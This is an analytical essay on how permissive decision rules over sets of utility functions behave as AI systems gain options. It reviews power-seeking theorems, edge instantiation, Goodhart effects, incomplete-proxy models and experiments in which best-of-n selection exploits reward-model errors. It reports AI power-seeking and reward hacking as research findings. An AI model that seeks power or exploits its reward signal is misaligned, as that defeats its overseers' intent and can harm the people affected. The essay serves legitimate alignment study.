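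Their general theorem applies to any decision procedure with adjustable parameters, such as the utilities of outcomes. Suppose that each parameter setting that makes the procedure choose a group of outcomes A over another group B can be rearranged into $r$ settings that make it choose B. If all the rearranged settings are allowed and none is counted twice, every orbit contains at least $r$ times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. For an agent that maximises utility over 1,000 old and 999,000 new options, $r$ is 999, which matches the 99.9% above.

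The theorem requires the agent's decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning that changing its parameters can redirect it from one group of outcomes to the other. A procedure that always takes the same action is not retargetable. The agent does not have to maximise anything perfectly, so the theorem also covers an agent that tries actions, estimates their rewards and picks the action with the best estimate.

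Turner and Tadepalli speculate that stronger training methods generally make agents more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the early deep-learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can direct it to anything outside. They expect that a later algorithm, Go-Explore, can be redirected much more easily because it explores well. They also speculate that more retargetable agents will tend to seek power, because staying active and gaining resources keep more outcomes within reach.

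The argument depends heavily on which rearrangements are allowed. Swapping the utilities of curing a disease and spreading it produces another function in the same orbit, but no reasonable reading of human values allows that function. If every admissible function ranks survival above extinction, none will rank extinction first, however many ways to cause it are added. The symmetry is more plausible for a learned proxy, whose scores on options unlike its training data may be close to arbitrary.

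The result is also much weaker when utility depends on only a few features. If every screen in Montezuma's Revenge can have its own reward, the reward settings that favour leaving the first room outnumber the others by roughly the ratio of screens outside to screens inside. Turner and Tadepalli then consider an agent that can explore three more rooms and whose rewards depend only on which items the player holds. In that case, the argument relies on swapping the values of a key and a sword, which guarantees only that at least as many settings favour leaving as staying. Adding many options may therefore do little to strengthen the result if they are new combinations of a few features that the agent already values.

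Even a large majority of the reward functions in an orbit does not give the probability that a developer will choose one of them, because developers choose rewards for a purpose and may choose from the minority. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results do not prove that anyone will build a power-seeking system, and that the tendency to seek power is no cause for concern in a system aligned with human interests. But a permissive rule permits the top-ranked option of every admissible function, so a designer who adds functions to represent uncertainty has to worry about the worst of them as well as the typical one.

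### Correlated scores and trade-offs

The independence assumption is doubtful for utility functions that a system learns from the same people, since those functions will rank many options the same way, which makes dominance more common. If each option's two scores are normally distributed and independent, one of any two options dominates the other with probability 50%. The probability is 86% if the scores have a correlation of 0.9, and 14% if the correlation is −0.9.

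Conflict between functions has a much larger effect on the count than these percentages suggest. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) reports that, with $n$ options and $k$ functions, the number of undominated options grows like $(\ln n)^{k-1}$ when scores are roughly independent but can grow like $n^{1-1/k}$ when they conflict. For two functions, these rates are $\ln n$ and $\sqrt{n}$.

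A fixed budget produces this kind of conflict. If two scores can add up to at most 1, the options fill a triangle, and an option near the sloping edge has little room above it for another option that dominates it. *Multivariate approximation in total variation using local dependence* (2018) gives a formula for the density of undominated points in such a triangle. Integrating this density gives about $\sqrt{\pi n} - 1$ undominated options, or 55 for 1,000 options and about 1,770 for a million. Maximality then permits about as many options as interval dominance did with independent scores.

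E-admissibility permits far fewer options here. Godrèche and Luck's formula gives only about 29 corners in all for the hull of a million points in a triangle. E-admissibility permits more options if the limit is curved, as it would be with diminishing returns. For points spread over a disc, the number of corners grows as the cube root of $n$, and the number of E-admissible options is about 9 for 1,000 options and 86 for a million.

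### Plans made of parts, and deliberate search

An AI system's plans are also related, since many combine the same steps. Twenty yes-or-no decisions make about a million plans. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, test ten such decisions, which make 1,024 options. An option's score on each objective is the average of ten random contributions, one for each decision. Across 30 randomly generated problems, fewer than 5% of the options are undominated with two objectives, about 50% with seven, and more than 99% with 20. The independent model predicts 0.7%, 40% and 99.9%, so it describes the effect of adding objectives fairly well even though these options share parts.

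*Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that in other combinatorial problems, the number of undominated options that are not ranked first under any weighting may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Maximality would permit all of these options, while E-admissibility would reject them.

A capable system searches for good plans rather than drawing them at random. One method for the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, builds up packings one item at a time. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) explains that there are typically exponentially many packings that fit, so the method keeps only the undominated ones, meaning those that no other packing beats on value and weight together. A system that searches this way finds a much higher proportion of undominated plans than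 random sampling would. It also finds plans that dominate its earlier discoveries, so the overall effect could go either way, depending on how many good trade-offs there are to find.

A search that makes only small improvements can stop before it reaches an undominated option. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counts the options that no close variant dominates, among 262,144 options with two objectives. On average, there are 82,093 when the correlation between the objectives is −0.9 and 672 when it is 0.9. A system that accepts only changes that are better on both objectives could get stuck at any of these options, even if a very different plan would dominate it. When objectives conflict, such a system may permit many options that a wider search would rule out.

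If each new plan is instead a random variation on the last one, the plans drift away from the starting point. Godrèche and Luck simulate this as a random walk. In one run of 10,000 steps, 820 points fell outside the hull of all earlier points, but the final hull had only 18 corners. For 10,000 independent points in a square, their formula gives about 113 such points. The drifting search therefore produces few permitted options at any one time, but it replaces them far more often than independent sampling does, and with plans further from the starting point.

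These counts don't measure harm. Maximality may permit 1,770 minor variations on a safe plan, or three plans, one of them catastrophic. The number of permitted options can also stay the same while each new option is more extreme than the one it replaces.

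## When permitted options are extreme and harmful

Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance all permit any option that ranks highest under at least one admissible function. The harm such an option can do depends on its value under the other functions and under the true values. The worry about capable systems is that this value falls as they gain options.

### The edge instantiation argument

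In *Edge instantiation*, the source of the smiley-face and cauldron examples, Yudkowsky argues for the hypothesis that for most utility functions people might write down or teach to a machine, the top-ranked option lies at an edge of the solution space and looks bizarre to them. The designers have an ordinary outcome in mind and choose a function that seems to rate it highly. The features that the function does not constrain then go to extremes, as in Russell's argument.

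Maximising the number of smiles always favours the tiniest faces. Ambiguous instructions would be a smaller problem if the machine instead picked at random from everything that counts as a smile. The result might surprise its designers, but random choice would not consistently favour the strangest cases.

A wider search makes this worse, because the same function that selected an ordinary plan from a few options can select an extreme one from many. Yudkowsky calls this the context change problem. Good behaviour with few options is therefore weak evidence about behaviour with many.

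Yudkowsky thinks that forbidding bad plans one at a time doesn't help much, because the best remaining plan is probably also extreme. If the designers of the cauldron-filling agent forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other machines to carry the water, and the room still floods. If they instead give it a utility of 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, it still prefers the extreme plan, because having many machines fill the cauldron repeatedly might raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

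A permissive rule does not protect against extreme choices if an earlier stage of the search maximises something, because the rule can only filter the plans that reach it. Yudkowsky's example is a component that proposes plans while trying to minimise its own use of disk space.

The argument has two stated premises. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so greater capability does not by itself lead a system to do what people meant. The other is that human values are complex. If people could write out their values in full, the highest-scoring plan would be what they wanted, however extreme it was. Neither premise implies that the option that scores highest on one function must score badly on another. Whether it does depends on how the two functions are related across the available options.

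### How one function's favourite scores on another

Suppose each option has two valuations, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is $r$. Then $u_2$ equals $r u_1$ plus noise that is independent of $u_1$ and has variance $1 - r^2$. Let $E_n$ be the expected highest value of $u_1$ among $n$ independent options. The option with that value has an expected $u_2$ of

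$$r \, E_n.$$

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) uses this result, which comes from the statisticians David and Galambos. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates $E_n$ as $(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$, which works for up to 100 million options. This gives the following averages for the option that ranks first on $u_1$.

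| Number of options | $u_1$ | $u_2$ if $r = 0.5$ | $u_2$ if $r = 0$ | $u_2$ if $r = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |

If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are positively correlated, the option that scores highest on $u_1$ also tends to score higher on $u_2$ as the option set grows. At $r = 0.5$, the chance that it is below average on $u_2$ falls from about 20% with ten options to about 0.3% with a million. If the correlation is negative, the harm grows with the option set, but slowly. At $r = -0.5$, going from 1,000 options to a million lowers the option's score on $u_2$ by only another 0.8 standard deviations. So in this model, Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the functions are negatively correlated.

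Better compromises appear even when the functions conflict. At $r = -0.5$, the option with the highest total among a million averages 2.4 on each function. The rules still permit the option that scores highest on $u_1$, which averages 4.9 on $u_1$ and −2.4 on the other function.

The model's main weakness is that it uses one correlation for all options. Smiles and happiness may be closely correlated when the options are jokes and gifts, but hardly correlated when they include turning matter into smiling faces. A correlation estimated from ordinary options may therefore be a poor guide to the dangerous ones.

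### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal distribution also makes very large values extremely rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns. Suppose, for example, that $u_1$ is a proxy equal to the true value plus an independent error. The true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds any number $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$. The correlation between the proxy and the true value is then 0.76, which looks reassuring.

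Among a million options, though, the largest error is typically around 100, while the best true value is only about 5. The option that the proxy ranks highest almost always has one of the largest errors. Its true value averages about 0.04, compared with about 0.4 among 1,000 options, so the larger set loses most of the benefit that the smaller one provided. If the errors were normally distributed and the correlation the same, the average would instead rise from 2.5 with 1,000 options to 3.7 with a million.

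In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general versions of both results. They consider all options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise without limit. Both proofs assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of these options returns to the average of the whole set. If the error has very light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit. The paper calls the first result "catastrophic" because selection achieves nothing, which is a milder outcome than the smiley faces.

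Even a high correlation may justify only mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest a rough limit for errors with thick tails. If the correlation is $\rho$, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller top fraction of options than

$$\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}.$$

The limit is about half the options at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far looser with normally distributed errors. At a correlation of 0.99, their formula implies that the proxy stays informative until the selection narrows to one option in 50 billion.

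Selecting on a proxy can leave people worse off than a random choice only if the errors depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but very large errors are most likely at the worst true values. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives another example, in which the true value cannot go below zero and large errors tend to accompany small true values. In one version, doubling a high threshold cuts the average true value to about a quarter. Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that when errors are normally distributed and correlated with the true value, selection keeps helping as long as the true value varies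 more than the error does.

Even when errors are light-tailed, selecting for high proxy scores can fail to find high-value options if the errors depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is again normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The proxy is correct on average at every true value, yet the highest scores go to mediocre options with large positive errors. The average true value of the selected options never gets far above 1, however strict the selection. Kwa and colleagues also sampled the scores of two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. The scores looked light-tailed, but the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of the true value.

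A permissive rule permits the top-ranked option of each admissible function, and each function has its own errors. One function with heavy-tailed errors is therefore enough to permit an option that ranks first because of an error, even if all the other functions are accurate.

### Attributes that compete for resources

Limited resources are one reason to expect negative correlations among the best options, because an agent that has already used everything available can improve one thing only by taking from another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this tradeoff for an agent with an incomplete goal.

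In this model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a lower bound. A cost function determines which states are feasible, and it increases with every attribute, so the agent eventually has to make trade-offs. The agent maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. Otherwise, the agent could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. This would increase the proxy score, so the score could not yet have been at its maximum.

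Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. If no attribute can go below zero, utility is highest when each is 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds only ad revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 for each of these and zero for the other two, for a total of 14.1. Utility rises at first as the system improves the proxy, then levels off and falls. In their simulations, it ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

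A second theorem describes when the damage can be arbitrarily large. Its condition is that, for any utility level, the feasible states at or above that level form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further gain in one attribute is worth less while each further loss in another matters more. Provided that a missing attribute can fall low enough, the condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level.

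The proviso about lower bounds is central to the critique by the philosopher Sven Neth. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can go below zero, true utility is $x + y$, and a state is feasible if

$$2^x + 2^y \leq 20.$$

The best state has $x$ and $y$ both at about 3.32, for a total utility of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at 0. Total utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). Neth attributes the better outcome in the second case to the lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why maximising the proxy does harm in only one of them.

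Compactness is also too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Neth replaces $x + y$ with an S-shaped function of $x + y$ that stays between 0 and 1. This keeps all the states in the same order, so maximising happiness still goes wrong in the same way, even though compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two conditions that concern the true utility of particular states.

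- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance.** Some missing feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state that puts this feature at its lower bound is worse than the start.

By the first theorem, maximising the proxy puts every missing feature at its lower bound. The result therefore cannot be the best feasible state if Minimal Balance holds, and it must be worse than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. Neither condition requires a precise utility scale, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance only on how states are ranked. The ranking need not be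 complete, which makes the conditions easier to apply when people cannot compare every pair of outcomes.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world has at least some of most things people care about. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of publications may gain at first, but if each paper's significance drops to zero, no number of papers can compensate. However, the conclusion is only about where the process ends and leaves open how soon utility starts to fall.

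The harm also depends on which options the agent gains. In Neth's example, more resources make maximising the proxy less harmful relative to the start, but new ways to sacrifice beauty, which the proxy omits, make it much more harmful. Suppose the resource limit rises from 20 to 65. Maximising happiness then gives 6 units of happiness and no beauty, which is as good as starting at (3, 3), and any higher limit gives a better result. The best feasible total grows faster, from 6.6 to 10.0, so the agent forgoes more value than before even though it no longer leaves people worse off. Now suppose the limit stays at 20, but the agent finds ways to reduce beauty to −10. It would do so for about 0.07 more units of happiness, and the total would fall to −5.7.

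Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. First, if the agent can hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy, gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. Second, people can keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes where a unit of resources currently matters most and least. If the agent holds the others constant, this process leads to the best feasible state. Neth objects that the second remedy requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

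### Functions that pass an alignment test

A utility function can be wrong in ways other than leaving out an attribute. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider researchers who test whether an agent's value function $g$ is close enough to the human value function $f$, and deploy the agent if it passes. They call a value function a proxy if it passes this test.

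To define a catastrophic proxy, they describe optimisation as a shift in probability. An optimiser starts with a probability distribution $p$ over the states of the world. As its power $k$ increases, it moves probability towards the states that $g$ ranks highest, and the result is a new distribution $\Omega_k(g,p)$. The function $g$ is *η-catastrophic* if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that covers all states,

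$$\limsup_{k \to \infty} \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)] \leq \eta.$$

In words, enough optimisation for $g$ brings expected human value down to $\eta$ or arbitrarily close to it, and keeps it there. If $\eta$ is the lowest value that $f$ can take, $g$ is called simply *catastrophic*. The definition is strict, since it excludes functions that lead to disaster under some optimisers but not others.

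Cross and colleagues consider a single agent with a single function. An agent that knows only that the right function passes the test could treat every passing function as admissible. In that case, their theorems have consequences for permissive rules.

The first model has a finite number $N$ of states, with values between 0 and 1. A function passes if it disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If $f$ is not constant and rates no state as a perfect 1, a catastrophic function passes exactly when

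$$\beta \geq \frac{1}{N}.$$

The proof changes $f$ only at its worst state, which it gives a value of 1. In the railway example, an agent controls two switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, diverting only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the train, and diverting both, which causes a crash, at 0. A test with $\beta = 1/4$ accepts a function that keeps these values for the first three states but gives the crash a value of 1.

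The same change works for any state, not just the worst. So if all passing functions are admissible, each state has a function that ranks it first, and all three permissive rules permit every state. With a tolerance of 1%, this happens once there are 100 states. With 99, only $f$ itself passes, so the agent can choose only what people most want.

If people rate some states as perfect and use at least three different values, a catastrophic function must lower the ratings of all the perfect states and raise that of the worst one. With $m$ perfect states, it passes only if $\beta$ is at least $(m+1)/N$. This gives the researchers more room for error, but it does not help a permissive rule. Raising a bad state to 1 without changing the others makes it tie with the perfect states, and the rules permit options that tie for first place.

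The second model has infinitely many states, which form a space with one dimension for each way the world can vary. Value functions are continuous and reach both 0 and 1. A function passes if the probability that it differs from $f$ by more than $\alpha$ at a randomly sampled state is below $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function passes for every $f$ and every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1, however small.

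To construct one, they compress the highest and lowest values of $f$ slightly, then add a thin spike that reaches 1 at a state where $f$ is 0. They add a dip to 0 elsewhere so that the function covers the full range from 0 to 1. If the spike and dip are thin enough, the random sample almost always misses them, but an optimiser strong enough to find the spike concentrates on it. They could put the spike at any state, so a permissive rule that admitted every passing function would again exclude nothing. A limit on how steeply functions may rise would rule out the thinnest spikes, but the theorem assumes only continuity.

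The third model is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Human value increases with each of several attributes, and the test guarantees that the agent's function increases with exactly those attributes. The agent can still be wrong about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. When the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic function can pass the test if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value of $\eta$ or less. The frontier here includes limit points that the agent can approach but may never reach.

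The proof shows that for every frontier point, some increasing trade-off between the attributes ranks that point first, so optimising that trade-off leads the agent towards it. For example, suppose a restaurant agent values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. One passing function leads it to spend its budget on as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

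If all increasing trade-offs are admissible, E-admissibility permits every available frontier option, just as maximality does. It permitted fewer options in the four-option example because only weighted averages of $u_1$ and $u_2$ were admissible there, and none of them ranked the compromise c = (5, 4) first. A curved trade-off that puts most weight on the lower of the two values does rank c first. Admitting all increasing trade-offs therefore permits c, along with every extreme option on the frontier.

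Even so, this test guarantees more than the other two, because it leads the agent towards the frontier. In Neth's example, a state with no happiness and no beauty is feasible, but no increasing trade-off leads there. The worst frontier points are the two ends of the curve, each worth about 4.25. Whether the outcome is a disaster depends on how bad the frontier gets. For optimisation to reach the worst feasible value, the frontier must contain a point that every other feasible point exceeds on at least one attribute. Cross and colleagues think regions with such a point are possible but not very natural.

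This result weakens one of the solutions in *Edge instantiation*. Yudkowsky suggests building agents with "full coverage", whose utility functions include everything people care about, so that no valued feature is free to be pushed to an extreme. The attribute theorem shows that covering everything is not enough if the trade-offs are wrong.

Cross and colleagues emphasise that they prove only that some of the functions that pass are catastrophic, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the function with the thin spike unnatural, and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and they have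 no basis yet for choosing a language.

That caveat is more reassuring for an agent with one learned function than for a permissive rule that admits every function consistent with a test. Such a rule ignores probability, so the option a function ranks highest stays permitted even if that function is very unlikely. But designers don't have to admit every function that passes. If they admit only a few functions that training actually produced, a spike matters only if one of those functions has it.

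### Omissions shared by the whole set

In the railway example, suppose the agent has two admissible functions: the human one and one that gives the crash a value of 1. The set includes the true values, which rank the crash last, but all three rules still permit it. Adding a thousand functions that agree with the human one would not change this, because the rules don't depend on how many functions favor an option. But the rules also permit letting both trains go straight, because the human function ranks that first, so the agent can still avoid the crash if it has a good way of choosing among permitted options.

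It may not have that chance if every function omits the same thing. Suppose the content recommender has one function for revenue and another for engagement. The first plan scores 6 on both and leaves community well-being at 5. The second scores 7 on both and reduces well-being to 0. If true value is the sum of all three, the first plan is better, by 17 to 14. Yet the second plan scores higher on both admissible functions, and its worst score is above the first plan's best, so all three rules exclude the first plan.

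Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof extends to sets of functions that all increase with revenue and engagement and ignore diversity and well-being. If a state has any diversity or well-being left, the agent can reduce that slightly to raise both revenue and engagement. The new state is better on every function, so it dominates the old one. In their original example, with revenue and engagement as separate functions, maximality permits only states where diversity and well-being are both zero. These states have totals between 10 and 14.1, out of a possible 20. E-admissibility also permits only states in this group. Interval dominance, the weakest of the rules, permits some states with more diversity and well-being.

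Several proxies can still be better than one. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining proxies for the same goal may reduce the effect of their separate errors. Neth also mentions making sure that the system does well on every proxy in a set, but points out that the whole set can miss a feature that nobody can measure. Averaging the proxies does not solve this, because if every proxy leaves out well-being, their average does too.

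Adding a function that gives weight to well-being would help the recommender, because the second plan would no longer dominate the first and maximality would permit both. But adding functions cannot exclude the railway crash. To do that, the designers would have to remove the function that favours it. Removing functions is also risky, because one that looks implausible may be the only one in the set that gives weight to something important. A larger set is less likely to omit a value but more likely to contain a function that ranks a harmful extreme first.

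## What experiments with many candidates and several reward models show

Researchers can enlarge an option set under controlled conditions by asking a language model for many answers to the same question. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes $n$ answers, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The answers are the option set, and the reward model is a learned utility function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a larger $n$ makes the set more likely to contain a strong answer, but also makes it easier to find an answer that exploits an error in the reward model.

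A *reward-model ensemble*, a group of reward models trained for the same task, is a finite set of utility functions. All three permissive rules therefore permit each member's highest-scoring answer.

Best-of-n draws its extra answers from the same language model as the first ones, so it resembles the random draws used earlier to count surviving options. A larger $n$ makes rarer answers more likely to appear, but it doesn't give the system new kinds of action, as the ability to launch satellites would.

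### Quality under a single reward model

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used up to 90,000 of the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used each small model to select the best of $n$ candidate answers, for $n$ up to 60,000, and measured the quality of the selected answers with the gold model.

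Quality first rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. To measure the amount of selection, Gao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary output, which for best-of-n is

$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the average gain in gold score over unselected answers is close to

$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. Because $K$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the decline is slow. If quality peaked at 100 answers, the formula would leave 56% of the peak gain at 60,000 answers, and the gain would reach zero at about 5 million.

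Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful. The formula only partly answers them, because fitting it requires gold scores, which don't exist for what people really value.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality cannot explain the fall. The coefficient $\beta$, which governs the fall, shrinks as the reward model gets larger.

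Gao and colleagues also compared answer-writing models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model wrote better answers from the start and gained less from selection, but quality peaked at almost the same $K$ for both, and the gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same. The more capable model therefore did not exploit the reward model more, which is some evidence against the worry about capability. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues note that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

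More recent experiments can check whether answers are correct, so they don't need a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta language model, and used a single reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a more varied set of reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

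A sample of 512 answers contains at least as many correct ones as any smaller sample drawn from it. The correct answers were therefore still in the set when accuracy fell, but they did not meet the matching condition because the reward model ranked wrong answers above them.

Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error, which tends to be large on atypical ones, from the reward. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, which differs more from the questions used to train the second network, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Selecting by the penalty alone worked better there, reaching 22.1% at $n = 512$.

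A permissive rule would have to replace the original score with the penalised one, because adding a function excludes no options. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, take a different approach and prove that a variant of best-of-n eliminates this kind of exploitation when quality is measured by how often an answer wins a pairwise comparison.

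The useful amount of search also depends on how much the reward model has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the design of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and single reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

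$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}.$$

Since $K$ is close to $\ln n - 1$, the number of answers can usefully grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, no method can gain more from the same data in the paper's model, and further selection risks lowering quality. An agent that gains options without learning more about what people value would therefore soon stop benefiting from the extra options.

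### Combined scores are not permissive rules

Experiments with ensembles usually combine the members' scores in one of three ways. *Mean scoring* takes the average, and *worst-case scoring* takes the lowest score. A *variance penalty* takes the average and subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance between members' scores, so answers score lower when the members' scores differ more. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that all three methods are special cases or approximations of one pessimistic score, and that they differ in how much weight they give to unfavourable possibilities.

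Each method combines several utility functions into one and picks the answer that scores highest, rather than returning a set of permitted answers. Maximality permits the answers that mean scoring and worst-case scoring pick, but E-admissibility may reject the answer that worst-case scoring picks, as it rejected option c in the four-option example.

The variance penalty can pick an answer that all three permissive rules reject. Suppose two reward models give one answer scores of 1 and 1, and another answer scores of 9 and 2. The second answer is better on both, but its mean is 5.5 and its variance is 12.25, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ its combined score is about −0.6. The first answer's combined score is 1, so the method picks the first answer.

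Results for single members are more informative about the permissive rules, because those rules permit the candidate that any member scores highest. Averaging the results of selecting with each member in turn gives the expected quality for an agent that picks a member at random and acts on the candidate it scores highest.

### Five reward models and up to 12,500 answers

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared selecting answers with a single reward model to selecting them with the three combined scores. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In half of the experiments, they also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

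With accurate labels, all three combined scores avoided overoptimization and achieved up to about 30% higher average quality than single members. With noisy labels, the advantage grew to about 75%. Mean scoring overoptimized in this case, but quality under worst-case scoring and the variance penalty did not decline over the range tested. Still, the methods differed little at the end. For reward models with 44 million parameters, the final answers beat those from single members 57.8% of the time under mean scoring, 58.3% under worst-case scoring and 58.2% under the variance penalty.

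The answers that individual reward models scored highest were noticeably worse than the answers with the best combined scores, so an agent that picked carelessly among permitted answers would lose much of the ensemble's benefit.

Designers may also struggle to tell which member to remove. In one group of five, the reward model with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize, but others with lower errors did. Keeping only the models that did best on ordinary data could have removed the most robust one.

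### Answers that only one member ranks first

Differences between ensemble members matter more when the members have less in common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and trained five reward models from each. They formed ensembles of five reward models, either from the same pretrained model or from different ones. They used up to 64 candidates for summaries of Reddit posts and up to 32 for helpful dialogue. They measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and used a separate language model as a second check.

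The results below are for summaries and the largest reward models. One reward model selects the summary it scores highest, and the gain is how much higher that summary scores than an unselected one. The scores come from either the same model or others with different pretraining.

| Candidates | Two models have the same favourite | Gain by own score | Gain by other models' scores | Ratio of gains |
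|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 50% | 1.48 | 1.13 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 26% | 2.21 | 1.68 | 0.76 |

As the option set grows, the members disagree more about which answer is best. The rates at which pairs of members agree imply that five members have, on average, about 1.4 to 1.5 different favourites among two candidates and between 2.7 and 4 among 64. The permitted set must therefore grow, at least at first.

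But the other members also rate each favourite more highly as the set grows. The earlier model of normally distributed scores predicts this constant ratio of gains for a correlation of about 0.76. So in this range, when only one member ranks an answer first, the others usually still consider it good, and by their scores it is not, on average, a harmful extreme.

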